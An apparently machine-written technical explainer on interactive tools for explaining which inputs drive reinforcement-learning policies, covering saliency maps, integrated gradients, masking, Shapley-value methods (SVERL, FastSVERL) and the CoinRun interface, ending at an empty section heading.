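# Interactive interfaces for exploring which inputs drive a reinforcement learning policy

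## Policies, their inputs and what an explanation interface does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step, the agent receives some information about its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. Over many attempts, it adjusts its settings to collect more total reward. This training produces a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action based on what the agent has observed. The rule is usually a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why the agent chose an action. An explanation interface is software that helps a person find out why a policy acted as it did. Some of these interfaces let the person look at the inputs behind a decision, ask questions about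 them, and change them to see whether the action changes.

### A car that has to decide whether to brake

*Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Kang and colleagues, 2017) trains a simulated car to brake for a pedestrian who may or may not step into the road. Each run, called an episode, begins when the sensors detect the pedestrian. At that point the car is travelling at 10 to 60 km/h and the pedestrian is five seconds' drive ahead. Every tenth of a second the agent chooses one of four actions: keep the current speed, or slow down at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s². The episode ends when the car stops, hits the pedestrian or passes safely, or when the pedestrian reaches the far side.

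The observation is what the agent receives at one time step. Here it consists of the car's speed and the pedestrian's position relative to the car, along the road and across it. A single observation does not show, for example, whether a person near the kerb is waiting or already walking. Chae and colleagues therefore gave the network the latest five observations, 15 numbers in all, from which it can detect movement as well as position. The observation history is the whole sequence of observations up to the present. This car uses only the last five, but networks with an internal memory can use far more.

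The designers had to write the reward themselves, and they wanted two things that pull against each other: no collisions, and no dawdling in front of people who are not going to cross. With the constants they chose, the reward at each step is

reward = −(0.001·d² + 0.1)·Δv − (0.01·v² + 100)·[collision]

where d is the distance to the pedestrian along the road in metres, Δv the speed lost in that step, v the car's speed, and the bracket equals 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. Shedding 1 m/s of speed costs 1.7 points at 40 metres and only 0.125 points at 5 metres, so early braking is expensive. A collision at 10 m/s costs 101 points. In one episode that Chae and colleagues plot, the trained car began to slow about 20 metres away, gently at first and then hard, and stopped about 5 metres short.

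To act well the agent has to look past the next tenth of a second. A value function is its estimate of the total future reward it will collect from its present situation. The braking network computes a version of this for each action separately, the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here s is the situation, a the action, r₁, r₂ and so on the rewards that follow, and γ a discount factor that makes distant rewards count for less. The policy takes the action with the highest Q-value, giving it a probability of 1. Many other agents produce the action probabilities and the value estimate as separate outputs, and an input can affect one but not the other. For example, a pedestrian far down the road might lower the value estimate without changing the chosen action.

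In simulation, the agent avoided collisions whenever it had more than about a second and a half to react, and it never stopped needlessly for a pedestrian who stayed put. These results don't show which of the 15 input numbers produced this behaviour. That depends on how the network processes them through five hidden layers with about 23,000 weights between them.

*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with ten practitioners in autonomous driving and neighbouring fields, one of whom described almost the same scene. A self-driving car keeps its speed while someone crosses the road, and the human driver needs to know whether the car has calculated that no collision can happen or has ignored the pedestrian. Both policies look identical here, but they would act differently if the next pedestrian walked more slowly.

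### The forms an input can take

An input is any identifiable part of the observation or its history. In the braking car, the inputs are named variables. For agents that receive raw images, the inputs are pixels. A single pixel means nothing to a viewer, so the usual display is a saliency map, a heat map over the image that marks the regions on which the output depends most. The viewer still has to guess what mattered within a marked region. At the roadside, it could be the pedestrian, the kerb or a shadow.

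Using detected objects as inputs avoids some of these problems. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reproduces an example by Iyer and colleagues from the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, with two maps for one decision to move right. One map shades individual pixels, and the other shades whole objects. The object map highlights Ms. Pac-Man and the pills on the path to her right, but not the icon for a spare life. Objects have names, so a written explanation can refer to them, and a user can delete or move them. However, a detector has to find the objects first. If it misses a pedestrian, the explanation will omit the pedestrian too, even if those pixels affected the policy's decision.

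Named variables suit plots and bar charts, but plots of numbers can be hard to interpret. In a standard exercise where the agent must balance a pendulum, the observation is the sine of the angle, the cosine of the angle and the speed of rotation. *Vizarel*, a visual debugging system (Deshpande and Schneider, 2020), plots each of the three over time and adds a drawing of the pendulum, because people find the drawing easier to interpret. Such drawings can mislead, however, because the policy receives only the numbers. If a rendered street scene for the braking car showed a child with a ball, the user could easily assume that the policy had noticed the ball, even though its inputs contained no information about one.

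An interface needs a time axis to show how earlier observations affect a decision, whatever form those observations take. A heat map over the current frame cannot show that a car braked because of where a pedestrian stood three readings ago. Wu and colleagues' interface, LangXRL, draws lines from past time steps to the present decision, with thicker lines for steps that matter more.

### Static and interactive explanations

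A good explanation can be a single picture or sentence, such as a heat map or "the car braked because the pedestrian was close". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) calls an explanation static if the user gets it once, and interactive if it is part of a repeated process that takes the user's feedback as input. Chromik and Butz make the same distinction in *Human-XAI Interaction*. They add a second distinction, from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, between explanatory interfaces, which convey one explanation, and exploratory interfaces, which let users investigate a model's behaviour and work best when users can influence the inputs. Static explanations are still more common, according to *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a review of 48 user studies of interactive ones.

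A user can do three things with a reinforcement learning policy: inspect, ask and change. Inspecting means moving through a record of what happened and looking at the inputs and outputs at a chosen moment. For example, the user can scroll to the moment when a car held its speed and check how much weight a pedestrian's position carried. Douglas and colleagues, whose work Chromik and Butz describe, put an agent's saliency maps into virtual reality so that people could examine them.

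Some interfaces let the user start with a question instead of the record of the agent's behavior. In *ASQ-IT* (2023), the user describes a driving situation through drop-down menus, and the system searches a library of recorded episodes for matching video clips. The system in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) accepts typed questions, such as when the agent will take a given action. It uses a language model to translate the question into a database query, then writes the answer from fixed templates.

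The user can also edit the observation, for example by moving the pedestrian two metres closer or removing the pedestrian, and run the unchanged policy on the edited version. Much of the literature on interactive explanation concerns a different kind of change, in which users correct a model's labels or adjust its settings until it behaves as they wish. Chromik and Butz classify this as "control". It is useful for repairing a model, but it cannot show what the original model depended on.

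The boundaries between the three are loose. For example, *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) proposes that users be able to ask follow-up questions, including what smallest change to certain inputs would produce a different output. To answer that question, the machine searches for a changed input and returns it.

Searching recorded episodes and altering a policy's inputs can establish different things. Suppose that in every recorded episode the pedestrian was near and the car was slow whenever the agent braked gently. Searching those recordings cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of speed, but altering the distance while holding the speed fixed can, provided the policy could plausibly encounter the altered observation.

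### Who the users are

Most knowledge of what developers want comes from interviews, and those by Wu and colleagues are a fair sample. The ten practitioners they interviewed worked on recommender systems, game-playing agents, a wind farm, autonomous driving and research. They wanted first of all to catch faults, which is hard because an agent that plays better than its makers will make moves that look irrational to them. One interviewee complained of being unable to tell a bad decision from a correct but sophisticated one.

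The interviewed developers also wanted to learn what their methods could not do. One team's car kept colliding with others in roundabouts. The explanations indicated that the policy was treating the roundabout as an intersection whose traffic lights it could not detect, so the team built a separate module for roundabouts. Another developer saw from a saliency map that an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II was attending to useless background, suspected a misleading reward, changed the algorithm and got a better result. Both accounts are recollections, and neither compares the explanations with ordinary debugging. They do show that developers count it as a success when an explanation identifies a specific wrong input and leads to a fix. Another interviewee found explanations such as "unit A attacks because it sees unit B" useless.

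Domain experts know the task but may know nothing about neural networks. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is meant for process engineers, who run systems of pumps and tanks. They would not know which explanation technique to request, and they tend to describe alternatives loosely, such as "What if the controller had been more conservative?" They want answers in terms of water levels and targets, and they want to know whether the policy's reasons would make sense to someone in their field.

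People who work beside the agent need to know when to rely on it. The driver in the pedestrian example is not trying to improve the policy and has a second or two to decide whether to override it. Another interviewee made the same point, saying that a person can overrule a decision that comes without a reasonable explanation. At this stage, however, Wu and colleagues had heard about end users' needs only from developers. All ten interviewees were practitioners who already used explanation tools.

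### General debugging tools

Developers are the best served of the three groups, and many of their tools examine training as a whole. One example is Vizarel, whose first version lets the researcher enter an episode number and pick a frame to see the state, action and reward at that moment. It also maps the replay buffer, the store of past experiences from which many agents learn, showing each experience as a dot with similar ones close together. *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL* (Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider, 2020) describes a fuller version, which draws the dots larger where the agent's value estimate was further from the value implied by the next step, a gap called the temporal-difference error. In this version, the user can also circle a cluster of dots to see which actions the agent took, or click a dot to open the episode it came from.

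Deshpande and colleagues walk through a case with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The error varies widely, which suggests to them that the agent overestimates its future rewards, and they name algorithms that might fix this. The walkthrough doesn't include a retrained policy to confirm the diagnosis. Vizarel, as an inspection tool, shows the inputs and the action side by side and leaves the user to infer the connection. The first paper lists saliency maps only as a future addition.

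*RLInspect* (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024) presents a tool that focuses even less on single decisions. It collects data during training and produces interactive plots of the states visited, the actions, the network's internal gradients and the rewards. One of its measures is action confidence, which is 1 minus the entropy of the action probabilities, averaged over a fixed set of states. For the braking car, four equally likely actions would give a confidence of 0, and certainty about one action would give 1.

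Confidence as Kalra and colleagues compute it need not approach 1 as training succeeds, although they argue that it must. They use a softmax function to turn Q-values into probabilities. If two actions are truly worth 10 and 9.9, the softmax splits the probability almost evenly between them, and confidence stays near 0 however good the training. In their demonstration, on an agent that balances a pole on a cart, they blame a fall in performance on gradients that shrank almost to zero in episodes 666 to 672. That does not explain why confidence had started to drop at episode 650. The plots are a reasonable place to notice that something went wrong, but they do not help identify which input led to a particular action.

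### From saliency maps to language models

Research on which inputs drive a policy has developed alongside debugging tools. In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues made saliency maps for agents playing Atari games by blurring small patches of the screen. In 2020, the same year as Vizarel, Hilton and colleagues published an interface for exploring an agent trained on the platform game CoinRun. In 2022, LangXRL let users edit what the agent had observed. In 2025, TalkToAgent used a team of language models to connect the user to several existing explanation methods. In 2026, Terra and colleagues used the language model only to interpret the user's question.

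Saulières reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and divides the field by whether a method explains a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. Within each group, he sorts methods by how the explanation works. Sequences have had the least attention, with 13 works. For single actions, he counts 54 works on feature importance (which parts of the state led to the choice) and 31 on expected outcomes (what the agent stood to gain). *BXRL* (2026) argues that this kind of division lacks a level between the single action and the whole policy for recurring behaviour, such as a car's habit of braking late. The paper defines the problem and leaves the methods to later work.

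Neither of Saulières's two questions separates static explanations from interactive ones, so he does not group the interfaces together. He lists five visual toolkits under whole-policy methods, four of them for experts who are debugging. The fifth, PolicyExplainer, answers "why", "why not" and "when" questions by pointing to features of the state. He lists saliency maps separately, under single actions, where they make up 32 of the 54 works on feature importance. Only five of the 54 construct an altered state in which the agent would have acted differently.

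## What it means for an input to influence a decision

An input's influence on a decision is how much a stated output depends on that input, according to a stated measure. The common measures give different results even for very simple policies. For example, a saliency map can mark a pedestrian as important to a car's decision to brake, while deleting the pedestrian may leave the car braking just as hard. Both results can be correct because the two methods measure influence differently.

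Suppose a car's policy decides whether to brake or keep going based only on whether there is a pedestrian in the road and whether there is a red light. It brakes with probability 0.9 if at least one is present and with probability 0.1 otherwise. This rule is simple enough to check every measure of influence against it by hand.

### Gradients

The gradient of an output with respect to an input, written ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes by a tiny amount. Neural network software computes it for all the inputs at once, so it requires the least computation of any available measure. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that gradients are efficient and have a clear mathematical meaning, but found the resulting maps hard to read. The pixel changes that raise an output fastest often could not happen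 in the game.

A gradient can also be zero for an input that settled the matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a small change to x in either direction doesn't affect the output. But if x had been 0, the output would have been 0 instead of 1.

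The toy policy has the same problem. Let p and r be the strength, from 0 to 1, with which the car detects a pedestrian and a red light, and let the network compute

P(brake) = 0.1 + 0.8·f(p + r)

This reproduces the rule in all four situations. When the car detects both the pedestrian and the light at full strength, p + r = 2, which is on the flat part. The gradient is 0 for both, so a gradient map would be blank even though the car has two good reasons to brake.

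Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline x′, which stands for the input's absence, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For f at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the toy policy, adding both a pedestrian and a red light to an empty road raises the probability of braking by 0.8, and integrated gradients assign 0.4 to each. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) explains that the same method can attribute an output to a hidden layer by treating that layer's activations as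 the input to the rest of the network.

Choosing a baseline is harder for policies than for the image classifiers that Sundararajan and colleagues mostly had in mind. They recommend a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, such as a black image. A policy's action probabilities always sum to 1, so no baseline can bring all of them close to zero. An all-zero input can also describe a specific situation. For the simulated braking car in the previous section, setting all 15 inputs to zero would describe a stationary car with a pedestrian at its bumper.

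Integrated gradients also depend on how the network responds to points along the path, including inputs the car may never meet, such as a pedestrian value of 0.5. Replacing f(p + r) with f(2p + r) leaves the policy's output of 0.9 or 0.1 unchanged in all four situations, but integrated gradients now credit about 0.53 to the pedestrian and 0.27 to the light.

### Blurring and masking

Another approach is to hide part of the observation and run the policy again. Greydanus and colleagues do this by blurring. For a chosen pixel (i, j) in the current frame I, they make a changed frame

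I′ = I·(1 − M) + A·M

where A is a blurred copy of the whole frame and M is a soft round spot, close to 1 at the chosen pixel and fading to 0 around it. The result is the original frame with one smudge. They prefer this to covering the spot with a grey square, because a square adds edges and colours that the network may react to. The saliency of the pixel is

S = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where u is the list of logits, the raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities. A second map uses the squared change in the value estimate instead, so the viewer can see separately what affects the choice of action and what affects the expected reward. Their frames measure 80 by 80 pixels. Scoring every fifth pixel in each direction cuts the work from 6,400 runs of the network to 256.

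The squaring removes the sign, so a bright region may have made the agent's action more or less likely. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities, but adding the same number to every logit increases S while leaving all the action probabilities unchanged. A bright region therefore doesn't prove that the agent would have acted differently.

A dark region can also be misleading. The method blurs only the current frame, but these agents have a memory. If the network can infer a ball's position from earlier frames, blurring the ball in the current frame may hardly change the network's output, even though the agent relies heavily on that position.

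Masking a whole object avoids having to guess what mattered within a smudge. In LangXRL, Wu and colleagues define influence by how the decision changes if the agent does not observe an object, and they combine the results into an influence graph. A convenient way to measure the change is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between P, the action probabilities with the object, and Q, the action probabilities without it:

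JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(a)·log₂(P(a)/M(a)) + ½ Σ Q(a)·log₂(Q(a)/M(a))

The sums run over the actions a, and M is now the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 bits if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 bit if no action has a nonzero probability in both. Unlike the logit score, it is positive only if some action probability has changed.

Suppose there is a pedestrian and no red light. The toy policy brakes with probability 0.9. With the pedestrian masked, it brakes with probability 0.1. M is 0.5 for both actions, and each half of the formula comes to the same amount:

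0.9·log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 ≈ 0.53 bits

The size of a divergence doesn't determine whether the action changes. If a car always takes its most likely action, it stops braking when the probability of braking falls from 51% to 49%, even though the divergence is only about 0.0003 bits. An interface that reports divergence should also show which action is most likely.

### When either input is enough

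When both a pedestrian and a red light are in front of the car, masking either one leaves the other, so the probability of braking stays at 0.9 and the divergence is 0.

A user who changes one input at a time would wrongly conclude that the car is braking for some other reason, or that it has not detected the pedestrian. Masking both inputs together shows the mistake, because the probability of braking drops to 0.1 and the divergence is 0.53 bits.

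Shapley values handle this case by considering every combination. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to share out what a group of players achieves together. Imagine starting with none of the inputs and adding them one by one in a random order. An input's Shapley value is the average change in output at the moment it is added:

φᵢ = Σ over C of [ |C|!·(n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

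Here n is the number of inputs, C runs over every subset that leaves out input i, and v(C) is the output with only the inputs in C. The factor in the first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in C come before i.

With "absent" as the baseline, v is 0.1 for the empty road and 0.9 for every other combination. Whichever of the pedestrian and the light is added first raises v by 0.8, and the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each of them 0.4.

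Masking gives the pedestrian a score of 0, and Shapley values give it 0.4. Both are correct because they measure different things. Masking measures how the probability of braking changes when one input is removed and the rest of the scene stays the same. Shapley values divide the whole difference in that probability between this scene and an empty road among the inputs. The 0.4 therefore doesn't mean that removing the pedestrian would cut the probability of braking from 0.9 to 0.5.

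Shapley values can also fail to distinguish between policies. Suppose a second policy brakes with probability 0.9 only if there is both a pedestrian and a red light. The first input added now contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.8, so with both present each again gets 0.4. The Shapley values are therefore the same for a car that brakes for either input alone and a car that needs both, although the second car would usually drive on towards a pedestrian at a green light. Masking distinguishes the two, because masking either input in the second car gives 0.53 bits. An interface that shows both measures would let a user tell the policies apart.

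The argument for Shapley values is that, given a definition of v, they are the only way to divide credit among the inputs that meets four conditions. The contributions must add up to the total change. Inputs that make the same difference in every combination must get equal credit. An input that never makes a difference must get none. If two policies are mixed, the contributions must mix in the same proportions.

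Other reasonable conditions divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the entire path. Shapley values split the credit equally because raising either input alone leaves the output at 0. The researchers call preferring one result over the other somewhat subjective.

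### Absent inputs and unknown inputs

The calculation above treated a missing pedestrian as a road without a pedestrian. It could also have treated the pedestrian as unknown, as if something were blocking the view. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, take this approach. Their framework is called SVERL, for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning. To find how the agent acts when it knows only the inputs in C, they average its action probabilities over all the situations it encounters that match those inputs, weighted by how often it encounters them:

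v(C) = E[ π(S, a) | S_C = s_C ]

Here π(S, a) is the probability of action a in situation S, and the condition is that S agrees with the present situation s on the inputs in C.

Suppose the toy car sees a pedestrian 10% of the time and a red light 20% of the time, independently. Averaged over all situations, it brakes with probability 0.324. When both are present, each input now contributes 0.29 instead of 0.4, because the baseline is the car's average behaviour rather than its behaviour on an empty road. When only a pedestrian is present, the pedestrian contributes 0.65 and the light contributes −0.07. The light's contribution is negative because learning that there is no red light makes braking less likely.

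| Measure | Pedestrian only: pedestrian / light | Both present: pedestrian / light |
|---|---|---|
| Masking one input (bits) | 0.53 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Integrated gradients from an empty road | 0.8 / 0 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
| Shapley values, missing means absent | 0.8 / 0 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
| Shapley values, missing means unknown | 0.65 / −0.07 | 0.29 / 0.29 |

The difference becomes more serious when inputs are correlated. In one of Beechey and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car comes to two road signs on its route. The first shows an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles, and the second shows an arrow pointing left and 2 miles. The car follows the arrows, but on this route either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the sign, so each gets 0.25 of the credit for turning right at the first sign.

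That split would be the same if the network ignored the distance. A user who then changed only the distance, to 2 miles, would see no effect, even though the screen shows 0.25 for distance. The alternative is to fill in the unknown inputs independently of the known ones. For a network that ignores distance, this gives the arrow 0.5 and the distance 0.

Beechey and colleagues prefer their own version because independent filling creates signs that do not exist, such as a right arrow with 2 miles, and they consider the policy's response to those signs uninterpretable. They add that neural networks usually use every input to some extent, so an exact zero is rare. Their version is a sensible measure of how informative an input is about the action. Independent filling is better suited to an interface in which people edit inputs because it comes closer to predicting the effect of an edit, provided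 the edited inputs are realistic enough for the policy's response to be interpretable.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

All the examples so far measured influence on the choice of action. SVERL calls this target behaviour and separates it from two others, outcome and prediction. For behaviour, v(C) is the probability of an action, as defined above. Outcome is the total reward the agent can actually expect. Beechey and colleagues calculate it by letting the agent act on only the inputs in C whenever it is in the situation under study, and on full information everywhere else. Prediction is an estimate of that reward, usually the agent's value function, averaged in the same way as the action probabilities.

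The car with the road signs shows how much influence on behaviour, outcome and prediction can differ. The car loses 1 point per move and earns 10 for reaching the destination. At the first junction, left and right lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the expected total is 8 points whichever way the car turns. The arrow and the distance on the sign each have an influence of 0.25 on behaviour but none on the outcome. Each has an influence of −0.25 on prediction, because the sign shows that the car is still at the first junction, where 8 points remain to be earned, compared with an average of 8.5 over the two junctions. At the second junction, where a wrong turn takes the car off the map, the arrow and the distance each contribute 2.5 points to the outcome.

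Several earlier projects applied Shapley values to value functions to explain agents. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that this does not explain performance. An agent without access to an input would probably act differently and so collect a different reward. A value function, however, estimates the reward of the original policy, which has access to every input. Hiding an input from the value function makes the estimate less informed but doesn't change what the agent does.

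Their simplest example is a grid of four squares in two rows, where the best move is always north. Each move costs 1 point and reaching a goal earns 10, so the expected return is 8 points from the lower row and 9 from the upper. The inputs are the coordinates x and y. The average predicted return is 8.5 when neither is known. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces the prediction to 8, whether or not x is already known, so y gets a Shapley value of −0.5 there. But the agent goes north and collects 8 points regardless of which inputs it can see, so y contributes nothing to its performance.

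Applying Shapley values to the value function can also miss inputs that influence a decision. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. Its value function is 0 in every position, so every square gets a Shapley value of 0. But when the opponent has two in a row, the agent needs to see those marks to block. The outcome version of SVERL gives those two squares the highest contributions.

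In another grid, Beechey and colleagues found that knowing one input, the agent's row, can lower its expected total. The best move is east from square 1 and north from every other square that the agent visits. Squares 1 and 2 are in the same row. From square 2, an agent that knows neither coordinate usually guesses north and can expect 6.83 points. If it learns only its row, then as far as it knows it could be in square 1, so it goes east more often and its expected total falls to 6.5. Learning only its column is enough to determine the best move and raises the total to 7. The Shapley values for the outcome are about 0.33 for the column (x) and −0.17 for the row (y).

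The same thing happens in Taxi, a standard test problem in which an agent picks up a passenger on a small grid and delivers them. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place, and earns 20 for a correct delivery. The inputs are the taxi's x and y coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. In one situation where the passenger is still waiting, the passenger's location contributes a lot to the agent's performance. The destination contributes a negative amount, because an agent that knows the destination but not the passenger's location is more likely to drive to the destination first.

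The Taxi example also shows how easy it is to explain a wrong number. The 2023 paper reported that y contributed much more to performance than x, and explained in detail that knowing y prevents heavily penalized pick-up attempts in the wrong place. In the 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues say that they had accidentally swapped the two values, and that x contributes more. They consider their original reasoning partly sound but say that it covered only some of the combinations that a Shapley value averages over. If the people who designed the measure could plausibly explain swapped values, users of an interface will too. It is safer to treat such an explanation as a guess and test it by changing the input.

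The same input can contribute positively to one target and negatively to another. Beechey and colleagues give an example from a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, where the code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct and in the right place. This clue helps the agent choose its next guess, so it contributes positively to behaviour and outcome. But it contributes negatively to prediction, because it leaves two possible codes, whereas a clue of zero would have left only one. Users would read a red bar for the clue as a warning about a bad input unless the interface made clear that the bar referred to prediction.

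When a car makes a decision every tenth of a second, hiding the pedestrian for one decision usually barely changes the outcome, because the car sees the pedestrian again a moment later. Beechey and colleagues also define a global version, which hides an input in every situation. This version suits questions about which sensors a car needs.

The 2025 paper proves that, under SVERL's definition, every input's contributions to behaviour average exactly zero when situations are weighted by how often the agent encounters them. The contributions measure departures from average behaviour, and these cancel out. This average therefore can't give designers a useful summary across many decisions. Contributions to predictions have the same property, but contributions to outcomes do not.

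### What the calculation costs

Exact Shapley values require an output for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs. That is 4 outputs for the toy policy and 32,768 for the braking car, which has 15 inputs. In SVERL, each output is an average over the situations the agent encounters, so the total work grows with 2ⁿ times the number of situations. Beechey and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at around the size of four-by-four Minesweeper, which has 16 inputs and about 175,000 situations.

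FastSVERL, introduced in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025), replaces this work with trained neural networks. To explain behaviour, it trains one network to predict the policy's action probabilities when some inputs are hidden. Many situations look the same once inputs are hidden, so the network minimises its squared error by predicting the average of the policy's probabilities across them, which is the v(C) that SVERL needs. A second network takes a situation and an action and outputs a contribution for every input. It is trained to make the contributions of each sampled subset add up to the change in v, and a final correction spreads any remaining gap equally over the inputs. Explaining outcomes requires another network, which estimates the reward the agent would collect if it acted on partial information.

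Beechey and Şimşek estimated each input's contribution to outcomes in a version of Mastermind with 8 inputs and 53 situations, small enough to compute the exact values for comparison. The mean squared error was below 0.01. At an error of 0.01, a typical estimate would be off by 0.1. The toy policy's contribution of 0.4 would still be clear, but a contribution of −0.07 could be lost in the error. Errors also accumulated, as the second network was less accurate when it learned from the first network's estimates than from exact values.

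They then trained the networks to explain behaviour in much larger versions of the game, with up to 36 inputs and at least 280 billion situations. The first network needed about 1.2 million updates and the second about 0.7 million, and these figures hardly changed as the game grew. Nobody can calculate the exact contributions at that size, so the result shows that training converges, but not that the contributions are accurate. In one position, the unused rows of the board got almost no credit and the most recent guesses got the most, which is at least plausible. In the small game, a variant of the method roughly halved the training time with no loss of accuracy. It skips the first network and replaces each average with a single randomly drawn matching situation.

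After training, an explanation takes one run of the second network, which is what matters for an interactive tool. Interface designers commonly use rough limits for software in general: a response within a tenth of a second feels immediate, a delay of about a second is noticeable but doesn't break the user's train of thought, and after about ten seconds people turn to something else.

If one run of a policy takes a millisecond and the runs happen one after another, masking one object gives an immediate result. Integrated gradients would take between 0.02 and 0.3 seconds, based on the range of 20 to 300 runs that Sundararajan and colleagues give. One of Greydanus and colleagues' blur maps would take about a quarter of a second. Exact Shapley values with a fixed baseline would take 33 seconds for 15 inputs, which is too long for someone trying one edit after another, and more than two years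 for 36 inputs. Running many inputs in parallel would shorten all of these times, but the 36-input calculation would still be too slow.

Beechey and Şimşek prove that a sufficiently flexible network in FastSVERL can learn the exact values, but only for situations the policy encounters. This limit particularly affects interactive use, because a user can edit an observation into one the policy would never encounter. The network will still quickly return a full set of contributions, but the proof does not cover them.

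## Inspecting inputs along a recorded episode: the CoinRun interface

A recorded episode contains only observations that the policy encountered, so an interface built on recordings avoids unrealistic edits. The user steps through the recording and sees which parts of each frame mattered to the network's output. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues built such an interface for an agent that plays the game CoinRun in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). They then altered the network to check what the interface had shown.

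### The game and the network

CoinRun is a platform game. The agent runs and jumps from left to right, dodging enemies, lava and stationary buzzsaws, and earns a fixed reward for reaching the coin at the end of the level. A program generates every level at random, so memorising a few routes doesn't help. At each step the agent receives one 64 by 64 pixel image and picks one of nine actions, three of which do nothing. Two small squares in the image's top left corner show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed as shades of grey.

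Hilton and colleagues gave the network no memory so that they would never have to display several frames at once. The grey squares let it detect motion from a single frame. The network outputs a probability for each action and a value estimate. The coin is the only source of reward, so the value estimate is the probability of finishing the level, discounted by 0.1% for every remaining step. If success were certain, a value of 95% would mean the coin was about 50 steps away, and 98% would mean about 20.

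To make the network easy to interpret, they also cut the number of convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of an image, from 12 in a standard design to 5. This concentrated object detection in the third layer, called 2b. Interpretable patterns were much harder to find in the other four layers. Developers inspecting an existing network may not find such a convenient layer.

### From channels to kinds of object

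Layer 2b has 32 channels, each of which scans the whole frame for a pattern and produces a number for every position. The interface applies integrated gradients to these numbers instead of to the pixels, which gives each channel at each position a positive or negative contribution to the value estimate. The baseline sets every number in the layer to zero. This baseline is a reasonable stand-in for an ordinary situation because the rest of the network computes a value from it that is roughly the same size as the average value estimate.

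Thirty-two overlapping heat maps would be unreadable, so Hilton and colleagues reduced them with non-negative matrix factorisation. They took a few thousand observations from recorded play and computed the contributions for each. They arranged these in a table A, with one row for every position in every observation and one column for every channel. The factorisation then looks for two smaller tables, neither containing negative numbers, whose product is close to the original:

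A ≈ W·H

Each row of H is a feature, a particular mix of channels, and W records how strongly each feature contributes at each position. A must also be non-negative, so its positive and negative contributions go into separate rows. Each feature consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the factorisation mainly picked out the channels that mattered most. Factorising the channels' activity instead would also have selected patterns that the network detects but hardly uses.

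A feature at this stage is only a list of weights, so someone has to work out what it detects. For each feature, the interface shows the patches of recorded frames that activated it most strongly. Hilton and colleagues used these patches to write labels such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "agent or enemy moving right". The patches show only the strongest activations, so a feature labelled "buzzsaw obstacle" could also respond more weakly to something else.

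A common alternative starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until a feature is as active as possible. For CoinRun, this produced shapeless clouds of colour in every layer except the first. Hilton and colleagues tried randomly shifting the image, penalising extreme colours and retraining on newly generated artwork, but none of these helped. They suspect that the network recognises objects by small arrangements of pixels, a shortcut that works on frames from the game but behaves unpredictably on other images. If so, editing a CoinRun frame by hand could accidentally trigger or disable one of these shortcuts.

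### What the user sees

The interface displays the observation next to two shaded versions of it, one for positive contributions ("good news") and one for negative ("bad news"). The first normally highlights coins and the second buzzsaws. Each feature has its own colour, and hovering over a feature in the legend isolates it. The contributions are highly concentrated. In one frame, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the total. The interface therefore spreads each contribution over neighbouring positions so that the size of the coloured area shows its strength, although this makes its location less precise.

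Video controls and a timeline of compressed frames let the user play the episode or jump to a particular moment. The display also shows the network's outputs and the action the agent took. The user cannot change anything in the frame. Hilton and colleagues list exploring counterfactuals among their questions for future interfaces.

In the published examples, the colours explain the value estimate, not the choice of action, although the method works for either. The distinction turned out to matter because when other researchers later moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it.

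### Failures and surprising steps

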